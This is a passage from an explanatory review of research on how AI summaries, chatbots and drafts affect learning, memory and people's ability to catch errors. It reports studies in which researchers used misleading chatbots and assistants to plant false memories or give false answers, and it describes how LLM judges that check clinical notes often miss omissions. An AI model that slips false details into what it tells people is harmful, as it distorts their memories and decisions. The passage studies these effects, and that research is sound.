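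Such differences do not explain everything, because the 6-point loss for the AI group as a whole comes from a randomised comparison. If hints neither helped nor harmed, the 61 per cent who asked for answers would account for the whole loss and would have lost about 10 points on average. That is nearly all of the 11-point gap between them and the people who asked for hints. This estimate is rough because the 6-point figure is itself uncertain. Liu and colleagues report a similar loss in an experiment on reading comprehension, but they measured how people coped with further problems on their own rather than how well they remembered a text.

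Assigning people to different kinds of help would be more convincing. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and others in which secondary-school students practised maths with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor, to support the students' own work, reduced the harm but did not remove it. Joshi and Vogel cite a reading program, ChatPRCS, that sets practice questions and improved comprehension, although their own practice questions made no significant difference.

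Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that getting answers from an AI can leave people knowing less, but much weaker evidence that questioning it teaches them more than working alone. Better readers probably also ask better questions, since seeing what is missing from a text takes some understanding of it. Advice may not be enough to help weaker readers. In the school experiment, the researchers explained active reading to the pupils, suggested useful kinds of question and showed them a video before they used the chatbot, but the pupils still learned less with it than by taking notes.

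## AI summaries in place of sources

People who ask an AI about a new topic often see no source text, because the AI has combined many sources into one answer. If they used a list of search results, they would have to choose pages, read them and fit the information together themselves. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested whether people who skip this work end up knowing less. They ran seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants in total.

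### The case for combining sources oneself

Suppose someone opens several web pages about growing vegetables. One recommends raised beds, another gives planting dates for a warmer climate, and two give conflicting advice about watering. She has to decide which advice applies to her garden and work out how soil, sunlight and water affect each other. In Kintsch's terms, she is building a situation model. An AI summary would give her the recommendations with most of those decisions and connections already made.

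Melumad and Yun therefore predicted that people would learn less deeply from a summary than from web links, even when both contained the same facts. They expected the difference to appear when people later gave advice on the topic. Those who had read a summary would feel less invested in their advice and write it with less detail and originality, and other people would be less willing to follow it.

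Beginners may still learn more from a summary. They may combine sources badly or give up after two pages, while a good summary shows how the parts of a subject fit together. The extra work of combining sources might only help people who know enough to do it well, which would fit Kintsch's finding that beginners learn more from a coherent text.

### Same facts, same platform

Participants in these experiments researched an everyday topic and then wrote advice on it for a friend. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. One group researched this with Google and the other with ChatGPT.

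Google and ChatGPT may have given the two groups different information, so the second experiment, with 1,979 people, gave everyone the same information. Each participant typed one query and, whatever it was, saw that information either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary.

In the third experiment, everyone used the same platform, Google, to learn about living more healthily, with either ordinary search results or AI Overview, Google's AI summary. In the fourth, other people rated the advice those participants wrote, without knowing which tool they had used.

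The results largely matched Melumad and Yun's predictions. People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice and felt that it was less their own. Their texts were shorter and more alike, and readers were less likely to take the advice. *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*, from Wharton, the business school where Melumad works, adds that independent evaluators found the advice less persuasive even when the underlying facts were identical.

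Experiments this large can detect small effects. With 1,104 people in two equal groups, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations has about an 80 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance. A difference of that size is less than half the advantage that the school pupils got from taking notes. The agreement between the experiments is good evidence that the difference exists, but it doesn't show that it is large.

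### Do readers open the links?

One possible remedy is to link to the sources in the summary. Melumad and Yun tested this with about 800 participants, using a version of ChatGPT that provided live web links, but the AI group still reported shallower knowledge. Only about one participant in four clicked any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*.

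This result comes mostly from people who ignored the links. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who commented on the work for Science News Explores, thinks that people who followed the links or checked the AI's facts would get some of the benefits of web search. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because people who choose to open links are probably already more interested in the topic.

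Readers outside the laboratory also often stop at the results page. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026, in which as many as 68 per cent ended without a click to a publicly available website. Many searchers presumably wanted only an opening time or the spelling of a name, so the figure doesn't show how often people skip a source they needed.

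A field experiment on Google's AI Overviews, described in ProMarket, used a browser extension to track what people did after a search. The overviews reduced clicks to other websites, mainly when they appeared at the top of the page. People who clicked through spent about as long on the site whether or not they were in the group with overviews. The overviews also didn't make people rate their searches as better or the information as easier to find.

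Browsing records seem to show the opposite. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used LLMs explored more of the web. In figures Firullo presented from this work, people visited about two more websites when they used an LLM together with a search engine, but there was no clear difference when they used only an LLM. Searches that displayed an AI Overview were also associated with visits to about two more websites.

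These figures compare each person with themselves at other times, so stable differences in curiosity between people can't explain them. But the same person may use both tools, and visit more pages, when a question is difficult. Google may also show overviews more often for difficult questions. The field experiment is better evidence of the overviews' effect because it compared a group that saw them with a control group.

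### Thin advice and thin understanding

Melumad and Yun assessed the depth of people's knowledge by asking them to rate it themselves and by having human judges and text-analysis software evaluate the advice they wrote. A knowledge test would have measured it more directly, because someone may write short, dull advice about gardening either because they understood little or because they didn't want to write more.

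The AI groups spent less time writing, and their pay didn't depend on how good their advice was. Some participants may have thought that a friend who wanted more detail could ask ChatGPT. Lack of effort could therefore explain much of the difference in length and perhaps some of the difference in persuasiveness.

Originality is an even less certain sign of understanding. People who read the same summary tend to mention the same points, however well they understand them, while people with a list of links may open different pages. Even in the experiment with identical facts, participants could have read different parts of the linked websites. Two students who have mastered the same textbook may also give similar answers.

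Laziness in writing doesn't as easily explain why participants reported learning fewer new things. But people are poor judges of their own learning, as the school experiment showed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. Melumad and Yun's participants made the opposite judgement, so they weren't simply impressed by the AI, but they may have judged their learning by how hard they had worked.

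Asking people to give reasons should test their understanding better than asking only for tips. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) had 91 university students research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google, then make recommendations and justify them. The ChatGPT users found the work less demanding, but their inquiry was shallower. This supports Melumad and Yun's account, though it still doesn't separate what the students knew from how much effort they put into their answers.

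A later experiment found no such loss. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) had 194 adults research one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Half used a search engine and half a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Before and after, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own position. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored the explanations from 0 to 4 for coherence and for how many perspectives they mentioned.

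They had predicted that the chatbot users would do worse on both measures, but found no significant difference. The chatbot users also spent longer on their research, whereas those in Melumad and Yun's study spent less time than the search users. Perhaps summaries do less harm when people keep asking questions.

However, the experiment is too small to rule out a moderate loss. With about 97 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The topics, such as school uniforms, were also so familiar that people could probably think of new arguments without learning them from either tool. And the researchers had to change how they counted arguments after seeing the data, because most participants didn't repeat the arguments they had listed before.

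### Unaided tests a week later

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested what 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States knew once AI was no longer available. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain technology, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. An essay on carbon capture, for example, might have to compare the technical, economic and political barriers to using it widely.

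All the students had a link to an introductory text of about 1,300 words, and they could also use the web. The researchers randomly chose some students who could use AI as well, and gave them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Proctors watched both groups. Afterwards, everyone answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without AI or other resources.

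On the immediate test, the students without AI answered 56.3 per cent of the questions correctly. Access to AI raised scores by 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, the gain was 5.1 points. Because only 68 per cent of the students with access to AI used it, the effect on users was probably larger. The immediate gain among users was about 10 points if access made no difference to the students who didn't use it.

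These gains are modest and rather uncertain. A rise of 6.7 points is a third of one question on a five-question test. A simple comparison between two groups of this size also has a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations either way, which is as large as the effect, although adjusting for what students knew beforehand can narrow it. AI access also led to more rule-breaking on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

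The test had factual questions about key information and conceptual questions about identifying the main mechanisms. The 6.7-point gain combines both kinds, so it doesn't show whether students remembered more facts or understood the mechanisms better. Scoring the two kinds separately would leave only two or three questions in each on the immediate test, too few for a reliable comparison.

The essays are a better measure of understanding, because students had to relate concepts and support their arguments with evidence. Students with AI access wrote only slightly better first essays, and the difference was uncertain. Everyone wrote the second essays unaided, and the students who had had AI access did significantly better on style and clarity and on relevance to the question. But a student can write a clear and relevant essay without understanding the mechanism more deeply. The evidence that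 AI access helped students retain what they had studied is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gave them a better situation model.

How the students used the AI may explain why they did not learn less. Of those allowed to use it, 57 per cent asked it to explain concepts, 31 per cent had it draft text and 17 per cent had it summarise readings. The AI group took about as long on the whole task as the other group, but spent 12 per cent less of that time writing and 10 per cent more reading and searching.

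In Contractor and Reyes's study, about half of the AI users mainly worked with the AI, for example by asking it to explain things, and their higher test scores lasted through the week. Another third mainly had it do the work, and the improvement in their essays disappeared when they had to write without it. The students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between the programmers who asked for explanations and those who handed over the coding. Gains tended to be larger among students with better grades and admission test scores, so access to AI may widen the gap between stronger and weaker students.

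### Why the two results differ

Melumad and Yun found a loss from AI, and Contractor and Reyes found a gain. Their experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Melumad and Yun | Contractor and Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI group had | A summary in place of ordinary search results | AI in addition to a set text and the web |
| Time spent | Less in the AI group | About the same in both groups |
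| Payment | Did not depend on the quality of the advice | Chances in a prize draw for correct answers and good essays |
| What the researchers measured | Advice and self-reported learning | Unaided tests and essays, at once and a week later |

The first two differences probably matter most. Melumad and Yun's participants could read the summary and stop, and on average they stopped sooner. The undergraduates still had the reading, and the essay required them to combine their information even if the AI had explained parts of it. Most of them used AI to help with the sources rather than to avoid reading them.

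Payment may have strengthened this effect. The undergraduates earned a ticket in the draw for every correct answer, and the researchers drew 30 winning tickets worth $100 each. This gave the students a reason to use the time they saved on writing to read more. A person who is paid the same regardless of performance has little reason to do more with a summary than copy out its main points.

The different measures could also explain the disagreement. If Melumad and Yun had given a knowledge test, their AI groups might have scored as well as the others. We can't tell without an experiment in which people get either a summary or links, read for the same amount of time and take a test later.

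This comparison weakens but doesn't refute the argument that people learn by combining sources themselves. The undergraduates with AI access spent less time writing and learned slightly more, so doing more of the composing oneself doesn't always help. But they still had to choose points and connect them, which Melumad and Yun consider the important part of the work. Contractor and Reyes's results don't show that a person could skip that part and learn as much.

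The school experiment compared a chatbot with note-taking, whereas Contractor and Reyes compared AI with ordinary study. Their control group studied as they normally would for a college assignment, and the students with AI did better. This suggests that AI can add something to ordinary study, even if it adds less than a good study technique does.

### When a summary is enough

In *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search*, Melumad accepts that a quick AI answer is sometimes enough. For example, someone who wants to know when to plant tomatoes gains little from reading five gardening sites. If the answer is correct, they can use it without understanding why and look it up again next year.

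A summary can also be enough for someone who already knows the subject, such as a solicitor reading about a lease.

The effect of a summary also depends on what the reader would have done without it. Melumad and Yun compared people who read a summary with people who had agreed to do a web search. Many people would not read five pages about a new medicine or a change in tax law, and without a summary they may read one headline or nothing. A summary could teach them more than that, even if a search would have taught them more still.

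A summary is least likely to be enough when the reader has to apply it to a case it doesn't cover, defend a decision or answer someone else's questions. If the leaves on a friend's tomato plants turn yellow in July, an adviser can't explain why from a list of planting tips and needs to know how water, soil and disease affect the leaves. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, participants gave advice but didn't have to answer a friend's follow-up questions.

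## False details and readers' memory

Most people in the experiments on chatbots and summaries received correct information. If an AI text contains a false detail, readers who have never seen the source text may believe it. Readers who have seen the source can compare the detail with what they remember, but memory fades, and the AI text may influence it. For example, a tenant who read her lease in March might read an AI summary in August that gives the notice period as one month. If she no longer clearly remembers that the period in the lease was two months, she may come to believe it was one.

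### The misinformation effect

After people see or read about an event, false information they come across later can turn up in their accounts of it. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Elizabeth Loftus began studying it in the 1970s, and SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes two of the early studies. In 1974, Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when asked about cars that had "smashed" into each other than about cars that had "hit" each other. A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none.

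In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published a series of experiments with 1,242 people, who watched slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. Some participants then received false information, such as being told of a yield sign (the American give-way sign) when the slides had shown a stop sign. They were later less accurate at recognising what they had seen. The false information did more harm when people received it just before the test than straight after the slides, presumably because their memory of the slides had faded by then.

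Loftus and her colleagues concluded that witnesses integrate later information into their memory of the event. But someone who never noticed the sign, or has forgotten it, can only answer from the later account, and will get the question wrong even though the account didn't alter their memory. Memory researchers have argued about these two explanations since the 1980s. Which one is right affects what might help, because a warning can prompt people to rely on an original memory they still have but can't bring back one they have lost.

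### Misleading chats and misleading summaries

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, including Loftus (2025), tested whether an AI could plant false details in people's memory of an article. Each of the 180 participants read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After the participants did a short unrelated task, the researchers randomly divided them into five groups of 36. One group had no further contact with the material. The other four read an honest AI summary of the article, read a misleading one, discussed the article with an honest chatbot, or discussed it with a misleading one. The summaries and chatbots all used GPT-4o, and the misleading ones mixed false points with true ones.

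Immediately afterwards, everyone answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten were about the article's key points and five were about the false points. Participants could answer yes, no or unsure, and they rated their confidence in each answer.

Participants who talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and recognised the fewest true points. A blog post, also titled *Slip Through the Chat*, reports that they were 2.92 times as likely to form false memories as participants who only read the article. The post wrongly states that every participant read all three articles, so this figure is less reliable than the ranking of the groups. The ratio also doesn't show how common false memories were. It would be about the same if those who only read the article accepted 10 per cent of the false points and those who used the misleading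 chatbot accepted 29 per cent, or if the figures were 25 and 73 per cent.

The ratio combines the effect of the false points with the effect of conversation. Comparing the misleading chatbot with the misleading summary better shows what conversation adds, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues found significantly more false memories with the chatbot. They also write that the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a moderate effect.

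Of the four groups that used AI, the people who had talked with the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in their memories. In Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, Pataranutaporn adds that people remembered less of the true information, and with less confidence, after either a misleading summary or a misleading chat. Hedrih again says the loss of true memories after the summary was too small to rule out chance.

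The low confidence suggests that many of these people were confused rather than vividly remembering something false. Some may have been making a reasonable inference. A summary is supposed to contain what the article said, so readers who saw a point in the summary but can't remember whether it was in the article have good reason to answer yes. That would be misplaced trust in the AI, which this kind of test can't easily distinguish from a false memory.

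### Why a conversation might mislead more

An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers suggests an explanation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 200 people watch a video of a robbery. Some then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading, either in a survey or in an interview with one of two chatbots. One chatbot followed a fixed script, and the other used a language model to respond to what people said.

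In one conversation, the second chatbot suggested that the robbers had arrived by car, when they had walked. After the participant accepted this, the chatbot confirmed the answer, repeated the false detail and explained why it was significant. A survey or a printed summary can't respond to a reader this way. The researchers think such feedback strengthens false memories, and cite earlier studies in which witnesses were more likely to misremember after an interviewer confirmed their answers or repeated a suggestion.

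According to the MIT Media Lab, where the experiments originated, people who used the language-model chatbot immediately formed over three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as people who took a survey. The comparison with the survey better shows what the chatbot's replies added, because people who took the survey also answered misleading questions. A week later, the number of false memories in the chatbot group had not fallen, and that group was still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

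Feedback could also explain the result in *Slip Through the Chat*, but the chat and the summary differed in other ways. A chatbot may return to a false point several times, whereas a summary usually states it once. People may also have spent longer on the conversation, and they had to write replies, which made them think about what they had just read. In the school experiment, pupils remembered more when they took notes, and similar effort could help someone remember a falsehood. To test which difference matters, researchers could give people a summary that repeats each false point as often as the chatbot does, or ask them to write a response to a summary.

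### Summaries of a car accident

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) updated the 1978 experiments with AI summaries. The study used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

The researchers first asked two models, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to summarise each clip five times. The prompt asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the fact that the car hit the pedestrian. SmarterArticles reports that every summary contained between seven and 21 mistakes, and that on average they left out 51.6 per cent of the central details. Thirteen contained an inaccuracy the researchers classed as critical. Twelve added things that were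 not in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles, and in one summary the pedestrian never entered the road.

This is a poor result for a simple task, but two short animations, two models and one prompt are too few to estimate a general error rate for AI summaries of video. The result is even weaker evidence about summaries of documents, since a model that misses a collision in a clip might still report it correctly from a written account.

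For the memory experiment, Sim, Eiger and Kohno analysed answers from 328 people who had watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. Some read an accurate summary, and others read one that described the wrong sign. Everyone then answered 12 two-option questions, including whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6 per cent chose the right sign, compared with 44.8 per cent of those who read a misleading one. When people were asked whether it had been day or night, 96.6 per cent of answers were correct.

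The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), this made no difference, and neither did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it. Labelling a text as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect readers who have no particular reason to doubt it.

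A misleading summary had a clear effect in the accident study but not in *Slip Through the Chat*. One likely reason is that participants in *Slip Through the Chat* read the false summary only minutes after the article, whereas those in the accident study read it at least a day after watching the clip. The 1978 experiments also found that false information does more harm after a delay. The accident study was also larger and tested a small visual detail that people may not have paid attention to. If timing is the main reason, *Slip Through the Chat* underestimates how much a misleading summary would affect someone who reads it days after the original. People often want a summary then, for example to recall what was agreed at last week's meeting.

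### Altered memories or missing ones

SmarterArticles says the misled viewers swapped one piece of the video for the version they read, and that 44.8 per cent is worse than a coin toss. But if the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error on that figure is nearly eight points either way, so the true figure could easily be 50 per cent.

The results could also occur if nobody's memory changed. Suppose that, of every 100 viewers, 28 still remember the sign from the clip, 39 don't remember it and go by the summary, and 33 don't remember it and guess. With an accurate summary, the first two groups and half of those who guess would answer correctly, or about 84 viewers. With a misleading summary, only the 28 who remember and half of those who guess would be right, or about 45. The researchers found almost exactly these figures.

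The summary may still have affected the viewers' memories, but researchers can't tell from a question with these two options. They could instead ask viewers to choose between the sign in the clip and a third sign that appeared in neither the clip nor the summary. Viewers who still remembered the original sign would choose it, and the rest would have to guess.

Comparing misleading summaries with accurate ones also makes the harm look larger than comparing them with no summary would. In the example above, people without a summary would have to guess if they didn't remember the sign, so 64 out of 100 would be right. The accurate summary would then have raised the score by about 20 points, and the misleading one would have lowered it by about the same amount. The true split could be different, but part of the 39-point gap probably comes from accurate summaries helping people.

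### AI-written police reports

Some American police forces use AI to draft reports from body camera audio. In *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the Federation of American Scientists notes that police reports are generally the only written record of significant encounters with the police. An officer who checks a draft has to rely partly on memory, so the check is less useful if reading the draft changes what the officer remembers.

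In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false information, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The false information made their memories significantly less accurate and affected how they perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Because participants learned about the incident by reading, this experiment is closer than the video studies to checking an AI text against a document one has read.

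Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. In their journal article, they describe the safeguards as largely effective at reducing the harm. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, they call the protection partial. Both descriptions can be true if the safeguards removed most but not all of the harm.

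To find errors without the original, people must remember it well enough to notice a conflict, so this safeguard should work best soon after the event and for details they paid attention to. They can instead watch footage to see the facts again, but this takes time.

Access to the footage may not be enough if people can choose whether to watch it. Møller and Pierri (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, had about 900 people answer questions about videos, some with an AI assistant. An honest assistant improved accuracy by 3 to 7 per cent among people who had viewed the relevant part of the video, and by 27 to 35 per cent among those who had not. An assistant designed to give false answers lowered accuracy by up to 32 per cent, even though people could watch the video. The experiment measured the accuracy of answers, not memory, but it suggests that a safeguard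 based on the source needs to ensure that people consult it.

Neither of Spearing and colleagues' safeguards was a simple warning that the report might contain errors. Older research on the misinformation effect suggests that the timing of such a warning matters. In one pair of experiments, people answered questions about an event and then read a misleading account of it. A warning soon after the account reduced its influence, which suggests that those people still had their original memories. The warning did not reduce the account's influence when both the warning and the final test came a day later. An officer who learns the next day that a draft was unreliable may be unable to use the warning.

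*AI-generated police reports raise concerns around transparency, bias*, by the ACLU of Missouri, a civil liberties group, argues that officers should record their own memories before an AI's account can contaminate them. This would preserve a version that later reading can't alter, but it might not protect the memory itself. In some experiments, recalling an event before reading a misleading account made people more likely to adopt its errors. Officers should therefore keep their first written account and check the AI's draft against it, instead of trusting that recalling the events first has protected their memory.

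### Errors that nobody planted

Researchers planted the false details in these memory experiments. *Slip Through the Chat* deliberately used a model to mislead people, so the results show what someone who controlled a chatbot could do to its users. Sim, Eiger and Kohno edited AI-generated summaries to describe the wrong sign. Spearing and colleagues decided which participants would get a report with false information.

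The 20 unedited summaries of the accident clips contain errors that AI tools made without being asked to. But the researchers didn't test how those errors affected people's memories. They didn't, for example, show viewers a summary that left out the collision and check whether they forgot it. Most viewers probably wouldn't, because the collision was the main event in the clip and central to their situation model. They have much less reason to object to a wrong sign, because both signs fit the scene equally well.

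Some unprompted errors are too strange for anyone to adopt as a memory. Above the Law describes a Utah police report in which Draft One, Axon's drafting tool, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because it mixed the officer up with a character from a Disney film. An error like this is unlikely to change what the officer remembers.

The honest conditions in *Slip Through the Chat* don't show how unprompted errors affect memory either. The questions about false information covered only the five points the researchers had chosen. If the honest chatbot made a mistake about anything else and a participant remembered it as part of the article, the test would not have recorded it.

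An accidental error as plausible as the wrong sign should mislead people about as much as a planted one, because readers cannot tell how it got into the text. But the average planted error is probably more harmful, because someone who wants to mislead can choose plausible details every time, while an AI's accidental errors will sometimes be ones that readers reject. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give people unedited AI summaries of something they had seen or read, find the errors in each summary, and test each person on those details a few days later.

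## What checkers miss in AI drafts and summaries

Readers who rely on memory have little chance of catching a plausible error in AI text. People who check AI text at work often have a better chance, because they know the subject and have the source in front of them. For example, a doctor who approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient can compare it with the patient's message. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how many errors doctors catch in this situation.

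### Faulty replies to patients

The researchers asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to fictional patients. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors planted in four of the drafts. Two drafts contained false statements, one a typo in the name of a medicine and the other outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two left out an urgent warning. One did not address signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave only general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

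In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed the fault in each of four faulty AI drafts. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports similar catch rates for false statements and omissions, at about a quarter to a third of each.

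Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each fault, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the fault in. Edits to a draft are therefore weak evidence that somebody has checked it properly.

The similar catch rates don't show that omissions are as easy to find as false statements. There were only two drafts with each kind of error, so the 20 physicians had 40 chances to catch each kind. Even if those chances were independent, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

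The faults also differed in how easy they were to notice, which could hide a real difference. A typo is easy to overlook because a reader recognises the intended word, and outdated guidance looks normal to anyone who missed the update. The draft about the sick child attributed the illness to a stomach virus, and a physician might discover what was missing just by questioning that explanation, but many omissions offer no such clue.

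The study shows that the physicians' review was a poor safeguard, but not how much harm the AI drafts added, because all the physicians worked from them. Working without drafts, they probably would have repeated the outdated guidance less often, but some might have overlooked the blood clot anyway.

Afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention dropped because most of the drafts were fine, a common explanation for automation bias. Researchers could test this by varying the share of faulty drafts and seeing whether people catch a larger proportion of them when they are more common.

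A survey of healthcare professionals, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, fits this explanation. Respondents said they verified 70 per cent of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, and those who had already seen errors checked more completely. But the survey can't show whether incomplete checking was careless or sensible, since an experienced clinician may skim the parts that are rarely wrong.

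### Why absences are hard to notice

In the invented lease example, the tenant could check the wrong notice period by looking up one clause, but nothing in the summary pointed to the missing £600 charge. To notice that without rereading the whole lease, she would need her own list of the charges a lease can include. If she has never rented before, her list may contain only the rent and the deposit, and the summary will look complete.

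Human review can work well for errors that appear in the text. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Many such errors are wrong words, which the person who dictated the note can recognise. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

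Psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for people's insensitivity to missing information. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) demonstrated it in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People estimated how often each group of causes was responsible, and gave about 8 per cent to a group called "all other problems". Other people saw a diagram without three of the groups, including the starting system and the ignition. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47 per cent, based on the estimates from people who saw the full diagram, but it rose to only 14 per cent.

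Some people may have counted a missing cause under a group that the diagram did show, such as a faulty starter under battery problems. Even so, they thought the shorter diagram was far more complete than it was. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing, so knowing a subject does not fully protect a checker from this mistake.

Knowledge does seem to help people notice omissions, however. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) found that people who knew more about a type of product were more sensitive to gaps in its description. In *Debiasing omission neglect*, Kardes, Posavac and colleagues (2006) found that people also became more sensitive to gaps if they considered their criteria for judging a product before reading its description. Biro and colleagues did not test this, but a doctor could do something similar by reading the patient's message and noting what the reply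 must contain before opening the AI's draft.

Omissions are also common in AI-written medical notes. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 AI-generated sentences in which clinicians found an omission rate of 3.45 per cent, compared with 1.47 per cent for invented content. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations in which AI-drafted replies to patients often missed clinical context.

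### AI judges of clinical notes

To reduce the burden on clinicians, a second AI, often called an LLM judge, can read the transcript of a consultation and the AI-written note, then flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether these judges detect omissions.

To create notes with a known gap, the researchers first had models extract a list of facts from each transcript and repair the note until it matched the list. They did this rather than compare AI notes with clinicians' notes because their audit had found material discrepancies with the transcript in all 98 of the clinicians' notes they examined. They then made faulty copies of the repaired notes, each with one change. The main test used 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered, based on 112 acted or scripted consultations.

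Eight versions of a judge scored the faulty and repaired notes. When the fault was an addition or alteration, the judges gave the faulty note the lower score 79 to 94 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so 50 to 63 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

This test was easier than normal use, where a judge sees one note and has no repaired copy to compare it with. Judges instructed to check for completeness and answer yes or no flagged 40 to 42 per cent of notes with an omission, but also 32 per cent of complete notes, so a flag gave a clinician very little evidence that something was missing.

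Fox and colleagues then compared five kinds of remedy.

- **Asking about completeness as well as accuracy.** The judges found more omissions but also raised more false alarms.
- **Asking for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no.** Both correct flags and false alarms became rarer.
- **Asking eight times and combining the answers.** This improved the comparisons between paired notes slightly, but did not make the judges usable on single notes.
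- **Changing the wording.** An explicit instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1 to 25.6 per cent. False alarms did not increase, but they were already at 12.1 per cent, too high for the judge to be useful by the researchers' standard.
- **Having a program rewrite the instructions.** The rewritten versions did no better on consultations the program had not used.

The researchers' explanation resembles the one for human readers. An omission is harder for a judge model to catch than a false sentence because there is no text to point to, and asking "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing definite to check.

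Their partial solution was to split that question into many smaller ones. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. One system that did this in separate steps caught 24.6 per cent of the notes that had an omission and named the missing fact. It wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of complete notes. A single prompt telling a model to follow the same procedure caught 36.9 per cent, with 6.2 per cent false alarms. Even the more sensitive method missed nearly two-thirds of the faulty notes.

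Both methods failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but the note still mentioned it elsewhere. For example, a note might leave an abnormal finding out of the examination section but refer to it when explaining the diagnosis. The seriousness of such a gap is debatable, since a reader who finishes the note may still learn the fact.

The five remedies may not fail with every judge. The judges in those tests could not reason before answering, and the single set of instructions that succeeded, which came from an earlier attempt at automatic rewriting, had failed under the same restriction. A Google Gemini model also did better with one of the ordinary designs, finding about 20 per cent of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. It still caught additions and alterations much more reliably than omissions.

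The lead author works at Composo, which uses an AI judge in its own evaluation work and so has a stake in better methods. But the study reports that this judge did little better than chance on omissions, a result unfavorable to the company.

### Comparing people with AI judges

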